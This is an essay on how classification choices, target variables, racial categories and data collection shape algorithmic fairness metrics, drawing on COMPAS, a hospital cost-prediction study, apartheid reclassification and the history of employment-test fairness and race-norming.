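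In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) apply the idea of infrastructure to the word "fairness". They argue that a definition of fairness seems stable only because people keep maintaining it by publishing papers, writing equations and building systems that use it. They also want to build their own infrastructure, a shared set of questions to help lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and engineers discover what each of them means by the word. Even within law, fairness can refer to how officials apply a procedure or to how they allocate resources and punishments. Mulligan and colleagues hope their tool will preserve "political visibility", so that people continue to notice when a design choice settles a dispute about values.

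Mulligan and colleagues attribute part of the bitterness over COMPAS to it being unclear how people were assessing fairness. This can explain only part of it, because ProPublica and Northpointe still disagreed once it was clear what each had measured. Better vocabulary exposes such a disagreement but doesn't end it. Mulligan and colleagues would probably agree, since they want to bring out differences between disciplines rather than smooth them over. Bowker and Star's argument also applies to their tool, because any list of questions about fairness will suit some concerns better than others.

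### Who decides what becomes visible

Bowker and Star use the term "practical politics" for the work of agreeing on a system's categories and deciding what the system will show. Some category systems have mundane explanations. The International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to code causes of death, began with about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets of the time. Nothing in this account suggests anyone benefited from the limit. The case is good evidence that an accident can shape what a government knows, but not that standards serve particular interests.

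A 1927 manual for recording simultaneous causes of death helps to explain why Bowker and Star think some omission is unavoidable. The manual listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million possible combinations. A complete guide to them would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each, and no doctor would have used it.

A 1986 study by Star and Elihu Gerson describes a clearer conflict of interests. At a health insurance company, doctors wanted very detailed billing categories so that they could charge for each procedure separately. Hospital administrators and data-entry staff wanted fewer, broader categories, which were more efficient to use. Outsiders saw only the reimbursement forms and the codebook, which gave no sign of the dispute. The study supports the idea that categories affect who gets paid. But doctors and administrators both made their wishes known, so neither is a good example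 of a silenced group. Patients might be, but the account does not include what they wanted.

Fairness reports raise a similar question about detail. A vendor might prefer to report only that its tool passed. A public defender would want the rates for each group at several cutoffs, because the gap between groups can depend on the cutoff, as it did in Broward County. The county's analysts might side with the vendor because a short report takes less time, but a judge who sees only "pass" learns nothing about the choices behind the result.

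Making work visible can harm workers as well as help them, as Bowker and Star found when they studied the Nursing Interventions Classification. Researchers at the University of Iowa created it to describe what nurses do, beginning with 336 interventions that ranged from giving pain relief into the spine to helping a patient cough. Hospitals had usually included nursing in the price of the room, and one nurse protested, "I am not a bed!" A detailed list would help nurses document their work and show what it cost. It would also help managers monitor nurses, break their work into separate tasks and give the supposedly unskilled ones to somebody else. According to *Classifying Nursing Work*, the designers specified the interventions but left the smaller activities within them vague to protect nurses' autonomy.

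People covered by a fairness metric can face the same dilemma. An employer cannot check whether its hiring software rejects disabled applicants more often unless it knows who is disabled, but an applicant who has kept a condition private for years may prefer to be left out of the comparison. Judges' situation is closer to that of the nurses. Auditing their final decisions as well as the scores may expose biased overrides, but it may also discourage judges from departing from a score when they have good reason to. So a critic who finds that a metric leaves someone out also has to ask whether that person wanted to be counted.

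### Complaints that do not fit

Most classification systems have a residual category, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", for cases that fit nowhere else. The International Classification of Diseases spreads these categories throughout its list so that uncertain cases do not distort the figures for any one disease. A large residual category can also be a sign that a question suits people badly, as it was when many Hispanic Americans chose "other" on the US census.

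A fairness formula has no category for counting the people it does not fit. It produces a rate for each group and a gap between those rates, so it does not record a complaint about anything else. When a court detains defendants on the basis of a risk score, the main group metrics reflect some complaints and miss others.

| Complaint | Metric that registers it | Where else the person could take it |
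|---|---|---|
| People in my group who would not reoffend are flagged more often | Error-rate balance | The press or a lawsuit |
| A high score is wrong more often for my group | Predictive parity | The press or a lawsuit |
| The court detains a larger share of my group | Demographic parity | The local government or an election |
| The score was wrong about me | None | A bail hearing or an appeal |
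| A week in jail would cost me my job | None | A bail hearing |
| Courts should not jail people because of a prediction | None | The legislature or a constitutional challenge |

A county's choice of fairness metric matters to someone who complains about error rates, reliability or the share of people detained, but not to someone who rejects detention based on predictions. She has to make her case outside the statistical report, and she may start at a disadvantage because the county can answer with a number and she must first explain why it doesn't address her point. Some complaints do belong outside the report. One defendant's job, for example, is better discussed at a bail hearing. Leaving these complaints out does harm if officials treat a passing score on the metric as a complete answer and stop listening at the hearing.

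Race classification in South Africa under apartheid is the book's most extreme example of people having to contest a category recorded on a form. Bowker and Star describe how officials assigned everyone to a racial group after the Population Registration Act of 1950, starting from the categories marked on census returns. The category determined where a person could live, work and go to school. About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and officials approved few. Applicants bore the burden of proof and waited an average of fourteen months for an appeal. Officials examined their skin, hair and bone structure. In the "pencil test", a person whose hair held a pencil in place could not count as "coloured", the official term for people of mixed race.

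Figures for 1968 show how much reclassification depended on applicants' own efforts. Officials moved 227 people into a more privileged category, all at their own request, and 38 into a less privileged one, only four at their own request. The board was also often wrong by the law's own standards. Courts upheld its decision in only one of ten reported cases about the merits of a reclassification. *The Book of Life* (2014) traces a change in the evidence officials used. In the early 1950s, they gave weight to whether a community accepted someone as a member, but by the late 1960s they determined race by descent, which they derived from earlier records.

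Under apartheid, an applicant could argue that she belonged in a different racial category, but not that the government should abolish the categories. A defendant who can correct her criminal record but cannot question how the county defines fairness has a similar problem, on a far smaller scale. The comparison otherwise fails, because apartheid's classification existed to deny people rights and the police enforced it. A fairness metric assigns nobody to a group, and its usual purpose is to detect discrimination. The South African case is strong evidence of what a state can do with a classification, but it provides little evidence about metrics.

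### When the records start to agree with the score

Bowker and Star call it convergence when people change the world until a system's description of it becomes true. If hospitals record only physical symptoms and offer only physical treatments, schizophrenia will look like a purely chemical disorder, because the records contain nothing to suggest otherwise. In a milder example, American psychoanalysts must use diagnoses from the standard psychiatric manual to get paid by insurers, even though the manual's approach conflicts with their own theory. Many now use its terms as shorthand among themselves.

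Risk scores can affect the records used to evaluate them. If a court detains everyone a score flags, the county can still calculate how many people it detains from each group, but it can't tell which flags were wrong, which it must know to measure error-rate balance and predictive parity.

If the court releases people under supervision instead, the supervision can distort the evidence. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups receive a high-risk label, and 60 in each group commit an offence. Probation officers watch group A more closely, so the police arrest 48 of its 60 offenders but only 30 of group B's. In the records, the label is right 48% of the time in group A and 30% in group B, although both groups offended at the same rate. An analyst who wanted predictive parity would conclude that the score was too harsh on group B, and might close the gap by lowering the cutoff for group A to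 flag more of its members. Officers would then watch more people in group A and find more of their offences.

Bowker and Star do not think convergence is permanent, because too many people and things are involved for any system to lock them in forever. Old categories such as hysteria have fallen out of use. Fairness research has not converged on one metric, and the number of definitions has grown. But convergence would be more likely inside an agency that reports the same figure every year than in academic journals. Researchers could look for it by checking whether agencies that adopt one metric stop collecting the data needed to calculate the others.

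### Whether a standard reflects its makers

Critics who describe technical choices as political often draw on Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* In its most famous example, Winner relied on a biography of the planner Robert Moses to claim that Moses had bridges over the parkways on Long Island, New York, built low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black people who depended on buses. In the best-known criticism, published in 1999, the sociologist Bernward Joerges replied that the rules already barred buses from the parkways and that other roads led to the beaches they served. This weakens the example more than Winner's general argument. Winner also discussed a mechanical tomato harvester that favoured large growers in California and drove out small ones, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. Fairness metrics have more in common with the harvester,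 because the people who adopt them may not intend to favour anyone. Joerges's criticism still suggests that critics should ask, before blaming a metric for an outcome, whether the law, the budget or the judges would have produced the same outcome without it.

Bowker and Star are more cautious than many people who cite them. They write that a classification is a product of tensions between several positions, "no pure reflection of a single position", and that nobody can predict how people will use it just by knowing who supported it. In one of their South African examples, the apartheid government had made general acceptance by the community a test of race. The neighbours of David Wong, a man born in China to Chinese parents, swore affidavits that he was white, and officials registered him as white. Parliament then changed the law. In *On making infrastructure visible*, Pinch also recommends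 studying how people contest technology in everyday life, such as traffic-calming measures and invisible dog fences.

The same caution applies to fairness metrics. Predictive parity suited Northpointe's defence of its product, but it is not a vendor's metric, since a judge may want it for reasons unrelated to sales. A county could meet a metric by detaining fewer people or more, and knowing who proposed the metric does not show which the county will do.

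### What it means to silence someone

The word "silences" could mean that a record leaves out a complaint, that officials hear the complaint but give it little weight, or that people have no part in the decision. A critic needs different evidence to support each of these claims.

Anyone can check what a record leaves out by reading the form or the formula. A report on predictive parity need not include false positive rates, just as hospital bills did not list nursing work. But people missing from a record can still make themselves heard, as nurses did when they organised and wrote their own classification.

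It is harder to show that a metric makes a complaint less persuasive. Bowker and Star argue that when officials replace an ethical dispute with a seemingly neutral form, part of the dispute disappears from view. In their example, a committee had to define the start of life for statistical purposes by counting attempted breaths and weighing the infant. Its rule gave officials something to record but left the moral question unanswered. A passing fairness score might have a similar effect on a judge or a council member, though nobody can tell from the formula alone. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same complaint about a risk score and attaching a favourable audit for half of them. If the officials who saw the audit took the complaint less seriously, even though the audit did not address it, the metric would have reduced the complainant's influence without formally excluding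 them.

Evidence about who took part comes from meeting records and from the rules on who may attend, comment or appeal. South Africa's reclassification boards allowed applicants to bring a lawyer but barred all observers. This kind of exclusion does not depend on a standard's content. A county can adopt either error-rate balance or predictive parity, whether in a closed meeting or after a year of public hearings.

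The COMPAS dispute shows why these meanings should be kept separate. Northpointe's preferred metric did not measure the disparity in false positives that critics complained about, yet that disparity became the best-known fact about the score. The metric would have been much harder to challenge if the company had been able to keep the records secret. A county that publishes the four counts for each group, as ProPublica did, lets anyone test the score against metrics the county has not adopted.

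## Choices made before the metric: groups, outcomes and data

Changing the categories used to calculate a fairness metric can reverse the result for a system. Somebody has usually decided which outcome to check, how to group people and which records to keep before anyone discusses a metric.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The study covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and had their scores, the data behind them, and the patients' later bills and medical records. Patients scoring above the 97th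 percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked a doctor to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The software did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care would cost the next year. The researchers checked its calibration for black and white patients against two outcomes.

| Outcome checked | Position on the risk scale | Black patients | White patients |
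|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | Median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost of care | Top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for cost but not for health. Black patients at the cutoff for automatic selection had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients at that cutoff. At the same score, they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

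The two results differ because black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the gap. Obermeyer's team suggest causes including problems with transport, work and child care that make appointments hard to keep, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat black patients.

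A metric computed on cost cannot detect this problem, because it checks predictions against patients' bills. If a woman with severe diabetes can't take time off work to see a doctor, her care costs little, so her low score is accurate and an audit of false negatives would record no mistake. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) point out more generally that when the data used to test a model have the same faults as the data used to build it, nobody can tell from the test when the model is wrong. Demographic parity would not have helped either. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected automatically, so comparing selection rates would have suggested that the software favoured them.

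To estimate what black patients had lost, the researchers simulated a different selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker black patients just below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People often misreport this figure. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), for instance, presents it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation swapped patients according to their recorded illnesses, including those from the year the score was meant to predict, and did not retrain the software.

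In a separate experiment, the researchers did change the target. They trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted, using two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
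| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness therefore almost doubled the black share of the top group. It also made that group less useful for finding expensive patients, since it then accounted for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the original disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

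None of the three targets is simply the right one. The programme existed partly to save money, and the industry normally predicted cost. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies has a reason to predict avoidable cost. Counting chronic conditions comes closer to measuring need, but a plain count gives a mild condition the same weight as a serious one. Using any of the three also assumes that the patients with the greatest needs gain most from the programme, which the hospital would have to test separately.

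The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, its black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its white patients. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut the excess to 7,758. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, other researchers describe a test meant to catch such errors earlier. It identified the least biased of the same three targets using about 1,000 patient records, but it can only compare outcomes that somebody has thought to record.

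### How people become groups

There is more than one way to assign people to racial groups. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, draw on the sociologist Wendy Roth to argue that "race" covers several separately measurable things. These include the box a person ticks on a form, the race strangers take her to be, the race she thinks strangers see, and physical features such as skin colour. The best measure depends on the question. The ticked box suits a study of disease rates, while the race strangers see matters more in a study of police stops.

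Using the wrong measure of race can hide part of a disparity. Suppose that 200 defendants are not rearrested, and that officials see 100 of them as black and 100 as white. The court wrongly flags 40 of the first group and 20 of the second, a gap of 20 percentage points. An auditor then groups the same people by self-reported race, which moves 25 people from each group into the other. If those who move were flagged at the same rate as the rest of their original group, the false positive rates become 35% and 25%, and the measured gap halves even though the court's decisions have not changed.

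This uncertainty affects the best-known figures in the field, which come from ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The Broward County records it used labelled each defendant black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other. Jeff Larson, one of the reporters, told Hanna's team that he did not know how the county had assigned those labels. Elsewhere, police may record race based on what people say, other state records or an officer's impression, and a person's recorded race can differ between files in the same jurisdiction. The labels may also depend on the outcome. Hanna and colleagues cite survey research by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner suggesting that people who lose a job or go to prison may become more likely to identify with a darker racial category.

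Hanna and colleagues want to keep racial categories because race still shapes how institutions treat people. They object to replacing race with groups that software infers from patterns of segregation, and they recommend that researchers explain their categories and, where possible, collect several measures of race. Their more basic complaint is that group metrics treat groups as interchangeable. A requirement of equal false positive rates is violated to the same degree whether the group with more errors is rich or poor, and the formula does not include the history behind the gap. This is true of the formulas, but a county can use one to find a gap and then consider history when deciding what to do about it. Hanna and colleagues also see value in reporting results separately for each group, as long as nobody mistakes equal numbers for justice.

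An audit that checks each group separately can miss unfair treatment of people who belong to two groups. Suppose an employer hires 200 of 500 applicants.

| | Applied | Hired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| White men | 250 | 90 | 36% |
| All black applicants | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| All white applicants | 350 | 140 | 40% |
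| All women | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| All men | 350 | 140 | 40% |

The employer meets demographic parity exactly by race and exactly by sex, yet it hires black women at half the overall rate of 40%. It hired 10 black women, when the overall rate would have meant 20. Ten extra black men offset this shortfall in the figures for race, and ten extra white women offset it in the figures for sex. White men are also ten short, but there are 250 of them, so their rate falls only to 36%.

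An auditor could check every combination, but the groups soon become too small. Two sexes, six racial categories, five age bands and a yes-or-no question on disability make 120 combinations, or about four applicants in each. Even if the employer hired 40% of applicants by lottery, about 13% of those groups would have no hires. So an auditor has to decide which combinations matter enough to check, or merge small groups until the numbers are reliable. But merging can hide disadvantage. Health and education researchers have pressed to split the US category of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, because the combined figures conceal badly off communities within it. A group placed in a category such as "other" may have no figure of its own.

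### Collecting the data that audits need

Organisations often don't record the race, sex or disability of the people they make decisions about. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) reports on interviews with people who build and check the systems used to make such decisions. Outside employment, health care and some financial services, few of them had direct access to data on race, so most did not try to test for racial bias.

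The hospital study gives a strong reason to collect the data. The software never used race and still produced a racial disparity, which the researchers could find only because patients had reported their race to the hospital. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes a similar problem during the Covid pandemic, when local and state records in the US often left out patients' race, which for a time obscured how vulnerable black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Not collecting the data can suit an organisation, though, because a company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it may face a lawsuit.

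But Andrus and Villeneuve devote most of their paper to how data collection can harm the people it is supposed to protect. The most direct danger is that somebody uses the data against them. Government agencies increasingly ask companies for personal data, and a record of someone's country of birth or language can help officials infer whether that person is in the country legally. An organisation may also find new uses for data it already holds. In 2019 the US government built a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and plan their rehabilitation. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to help decide which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic, a use its designers had not planned for.

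Fear of such uses can also distort the data. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had passed users' HIV status to analytics firms, far fewer shared their status. If the people with the most to fear are the ones who decline to answer, an audit will be least reliable for them.

Some organisations estimate which group people belong to instead of asking them. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a common method in the United States, estimates race from a person's surname and postcode. People don't get to correct these estimates, and the method can't distinguish groups that the census combines. Wrong estimates can also shrink the measured gap between groups, as the mismatched labels did in the example of the 200 defendants.

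Andrus and Villeneuve add that whoever holds the data gains power over what counts as unfair. A company can test for the kinds of bias it knows how to fix and advertise the result. They cite the insurance industry, which used statistics on group risk to win acceptance for "actuarial fairness", the idea that people should pay for their own risk. On that view, charging someone more because of a trait she cannot change is fair if the trait predicts higher claims. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* warns that collecting data to fix a biased system can distract from whether anyone should use the system.

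European law reflects both worries. The EU's data protection rules treat data on ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and health as sensitive. According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), recruiters generally cannot rely on applicants' consent to process such data for fairness checks. An applicant who wants the job is not in a good position to refuse. An amendment to the EU's AI Act has since widened the legal grounds for using such data this way, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the conditions in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Using the data must be strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate, and the organisation must limit reuse and delete the data once the bias is corrected. Deletion protects the people the data describes, but it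 may also prevent an outsider from later checking the same decisions with different groups or a different metric.

Technical methods can reduce the conflict. *Co-designing for Compliance* proposes that a trusted third party collect the sensitive data, so that the employer need not hold them. Other systems calculate group totals while the data stay encrypted. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) deals with estimating fairness when an organisation's records lack the relevant traits, as when a bank knows applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. Outside data can sometimes narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose a bank approves 20 of 100 applicants from a district, and a survey indicates that 90 of the 100 belong to a minority. At most ten approvals went to the others, so the bank can work out that between ten and twenty went to the minority, an approval rate of 11% to 22%,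 without learning any individual's ethnicity.

Encryption does not give people a say in the categories or in the definition of bias, so Andrus and Villeneuve favour data trusts and cooperatives, in which people help decide what to collect about them and how to use it. They admit that companies have little reason to deal with such bodies unless forced to, and that poor people may feel pressure to sell their data. Most of the harms they document come from disclosure, reuse or bad categories, not from comparing groups as such. This is a reason to collect data where enforceable rules limit who can see them, as in a hospital that already records race. Where people have good reason to distrust the organisation that would hold the data, interviews and other small-scale studies may be the safer way to look for discrimination.

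### How a sales goal became a credit score

The hospital study shows the effect of a choice of target, but not how people made it. Passi and Barocas observed such a choice being made. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company for six months in 2017, and their study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. A subsidiary they call CarCorp (they changed all the names) sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

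People at CarCorp disagreed about what made a good lead. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance. The task was then to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists decided they had too little information to predict dealers' decisions.

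The team turned to credit scores, which it had for about 10% of leads, and only as approximate ranges. Market research and trade wisdom suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. Using that threshold also meant the team no longer had to reconcile all the different ranges its suppliers used. So the team defined a good lead as a person with a credit score above 500. The model did little better than a coin flip for people near the threshold. Free government data did not improve it, the team decided against buying more data, and the company halted the project two months later.

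The two versions would have treated borrowers differently. Matching might have sent almost anyone to the dealer most likely to accept them. The threshold would have excluded people scoring below 500, even if dealers had financed people like them before. A fairness metric computed on the threshold would have counted their exclusion as correct, much as an audit based on cost would have overlooked the diabetic woman. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer. It would have learned from dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them, while under the threshold dealers might have met customers they would otherwise have ignored.

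Managers, business analysts and data scientists made these decisions together. Dealers attended no meetings but influenced the decisions by not sharing their approval records. The account describes no role for borrowers in the discussions. Passi and Barocas found that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of its choices, which depended mostly on the available data, the cost of buying more and what a model could handle. This is good evidence that people can make a choice with consequences for borrowers without intending to favour one group over another. However, the evidence comes from one project, which the researchers chose because its process was unusually visible. The project never went into use, so it affected no borrowers. The researchers report seeing similar dynamics in the company's other projects.

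Formulating a problem involves choosing inputs and a "prediction universe" (the people the model covers) as well as a target, according to *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023). *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital programme to examine how the choice of inputs affects who gets a place. The prediction universe can matter just as much, since every patient in the hospital study had insurance and a sick person without it would have been missing from the scores and from every metric applied to them.

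### Whether the earlier choices matter more

In the hospital's case, the choice of target mattered more than requiring calibration or demographic parity would have. The score was already close to calibrated on cost, so requiring calibration would have changed little. Requiring demographic parity without changing the target would have given black patients about 12% of the automatic places, in line with their share of the sample. That is fewer than the 14.1% they received when the researchers trained a model on cost, and less than half of the 26.7% they received when the target was chronic conditions.

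In the invented county court example, switching from a single cutoff to demographic parity cut group A's detention rate by more than half, with the outcome and the groups unchanged. The choice of metric can therefore shift benefits on the same scale as the choice of target. The target is likely to matter most when the possible outcomes rank people very differently, as cost and illness did. The metric may matter more when the outcomes rank people in nearly the same order but base rates differ widely between groups.

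Comparing the two is also partly artificial, since the researchers discovered the hospital's problem by applying an ordinary metric, calibration, which was useful because they had chosen a better outcome. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that when an institution fixes its objective before calling in auditors, the audit may certify an unequal policy. They propose a "power test" that would begin with the question of who defined the problem. According to Passi and Barocas, that question tends to come too late because teams settle on a target early and quickly, before they know whether the system will work, and rarely go back to it.

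An agency could measure how much each of these choices matters in its own system by training the model on each plausible target, applying each plausible metric to the results, and counting how many people gain or lose a place at each step. The hospital researchers did the first step with records the hospital already held.

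## The dispute over fair employment tests, 1960s to 1991

Psychologists who study tests proposed most of today's group fairness metrics between 1966 and 1976. In 1981 a federal agency began adjusting test scores so that job seekers of different races would be referred to employers at equal rates. Unlike the argument over COMPAS, this one ended in a law, when Congress banned the method in 1991.

### What the Civil Rights Act made urgent

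The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited race discrimination by employers with fifteen or more workers and by organizations that received federal money, including universities. Anyone who selected people by test now had to ask whether the test discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the first mathematical definitions of unfairness to that question.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 left room for argument over employment tests. As the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* explains, Congress let employers use professionally developed ability tests and did not require anyone to give preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance. But it also prohibited practices that "adversely affect" someone's employment because of race. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that this prohibition covered practices that look neutral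 but exclude one group more than another, an effect known as disparate impact, unless the employer can show that they relate to the job.

Black applicants scored lower on average on many ability tests, a gap that the National Academies link to generations of economic and educational disadvantage. Employers therefore risked lawsuits from black applicants if they relied on a test and from white applicants if they compensated for the gap. Proving that a test predicted job performance was expensive, and Madigan, Scott and colleagues report in *Employment Testing* that many employers gave up testing instead. In 1969, the Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests. Defenders of testing replied that interviews would let in more prejudice.

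### Rival rules for the same applicants

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed the first formal definition of test bias in 1966 and published it in a journal in 1968. Under her definition, a test is biased against a group if the line that best predicts later performance from test scores for everyone together consistently predicts too low for that group's members. This rule is close to calibration within groups. Cleary compared college entrance scores with grades at three colleges, identifying black students partly from class photographs, and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the test predicted higher grades for black students than they earned, though Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the grades may have been more biased than the test.

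Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still shut out a group whose members could often do the work. He wanted each group's selection rate to be proportional to its success rate:

share selected / share who would succeed = the same in every group

If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. No metric in common use today matches this rule.

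Nancy Cole, a researcher at the American College Testing Program, looked only at the people who would succeed. Her 1973 rule was

P(selected | would succeed) = the same in every group

This is the half of error-rate balance that concerns false negatives, and computer scientists now call it equality of opportunity. In the same year, Robert Linn described predictive parity but did not recommend it.

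In *Bias in Selection*, Cole applied the rules to invented applicants. In one example, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The same prediction line fits both groups. Of the minority applicants, 31% would succeed, compared with 50% of the majority applicants.

| Rule | Closest modern metric | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|
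| Cleary | Calibration within groups | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | None in common use | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | Equal false negative rates | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington, with a weight of 0.5 | None (here it gives demographic parity) | 20% | 20% |

Moving from Cleary's rule to Cole's transfers about twelve places from majority to minority applicants. The institution also loses something, because about 60% of the minority applicants it selects would succeed, compared with 77% of the majority applicants. But the loss is modest, as the largest fall in the overall success rate across five examples was from 88% to 81%. Cole thought that Cleary's rule served institutions and that applicants' rights should usually come first. She also anticipated Hardt and colleagues' argument that a rule like hers encourages better prediction.

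### Stating the weight openly

Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules conflict unless the test predicts performance perfectly or group membership is uncorrelated with performance. In 2016, Kleinberg and colleagues found much the same two exceptions for risk scores.

Darlington's remedy was to stop searching for a neutral definition and write down how much the institution values selecting minority applicants. It would then choose people by their predicted value of

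Y − kC

where Y is later performance, C is 1 for a majority applicant and 0 for a minority applicant, and k is the weight. A college that measures performance by grade average and sets k at 0.3 treats a minority student with an average of 2.9 as equal to a majority student with 3.2. Setting k at zero gives Cleary's rule.

Cole disliked the "a priori favoritism" in Darlington's proposal and feared that it would distract institutions from whether the people they chose could succeed. But in two of her own examples, her rule selected more minority applicants than a weight of 0.5 did. Her rule could thus favour the minority group more than Darlington's did, without requiring anyone to state a weight.

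In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick argued that the rival rules are inconsistent because applying the same standard to rejection instead of selection often gives a different result. In the example above, Thorndike's rule selects both groups at 0.43 times their success rates, which looks even-handed. But it rejects minority applicants at 1.25 times their failure rate and majority applicants at 1.57 times theirs, which looks unfair to the majority. The standard can hold for both selection and rejection only if the groups have equal success rates or the institution selects exactly as many people from each group as would succeed.

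This is a good objection to calling Thorndike's rule *the* definition of fairness. It is weaker against Cole's, because someone can consistently believe that it is wrong to turn away a capable person but not an incapable one. Petersen and Novick also went too far in claiming that equal treatment of the capable and the incapable requires equal success rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify the flaw, and the county court in the earlier example equalised both error rates even though the base rates differed.

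Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to assign a value to each possible result and choose the policy with the highest expected total, the approach Petersen took in *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection* (1976). Suppose a college with plenty of places counts a majority graduate as a gain of 2, a minority graduate as a gain of 3, any dropout as a loss of 3 and any rejection as zero. It should then admit majority applicants whose chance of graduating is above 60% and minority applicants whose chance is above 50%. Critics can see exactly which values the college assumed, but the calculation does not show whether those values are right.

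### Why the debate faded

By the mid-1970s, several researchers working on mathematical definitions of test fairness were saying that the definitions expressed different values and that there was no statistical basis for choosing between them. Research on such definitions nearly stopped after 1976. In a retrospective that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, Cole herself called the results "ultimately disappointing" because nobody had found an agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

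Meanwhile, test makers began comparing people from different groups who had the same total score, to see whether one group did worse on a particular question. This problem was more manageable because they could examine or drop the question without deciding how many people from each group a college should admit. Gottfredson points out in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* that the profession, in its 1985 standards, adopted Cleary's approach as the technical test for bias but treated fairness as a social and political matter. This left test users to decide what was fair.

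### Percentiles within racial groups

The US Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, helped state job offices refer applicants to employers. Its General Aptitude Test Battery measured reasoning, perception and dexterity. Around 1980 its researchers concluded that the test could predict performance in nearly all jobs, not just the few hundred they had checked it for. Referring the highest scorers first would give employers better workers but send them few black or Hispanic applicants.

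In 1981 the agency began encouraging states to use within-group scoring. An office converted each applicant's raw score into a percentile among black, Hispanic or "other" test takers and referred people in order of percentile. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. This produced approximate demographic parity in referrals. The new scoring formalized an existing practice. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999), which reprints the department's 1991 decision, explains that offices had already been referring minority applicants in proportion to their numbers when they used tests that nobody had validated for the job.

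Black and Hispanic applicants gained referrals, and employers could use a test with less fear of a disparate impact claim. White and Asian applicants with higher raw scores moved down the queue, usually without knowing it. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a magazine article hostile to the practice, describes a Virginia applicant whose handout said that a score of 50 meant he had beaten 49% of test takers nationwide, when his percentile compared him only with his own group. By 1991 about 30 state agencies used the test for some 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*, though no office relied on it for most referrals.

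The Justice Department objected to the scoring in 1986. William Bradford Reynolds, who headed its civil rights division, argued that the law must ignore race even when the government means to help, and that the scoring was intentional discrimination. The department threatened to sue. The Justice and Labor departments then agreed that the Employment Service would stop extending the system until a committee of the National Research Council had reviewed it.

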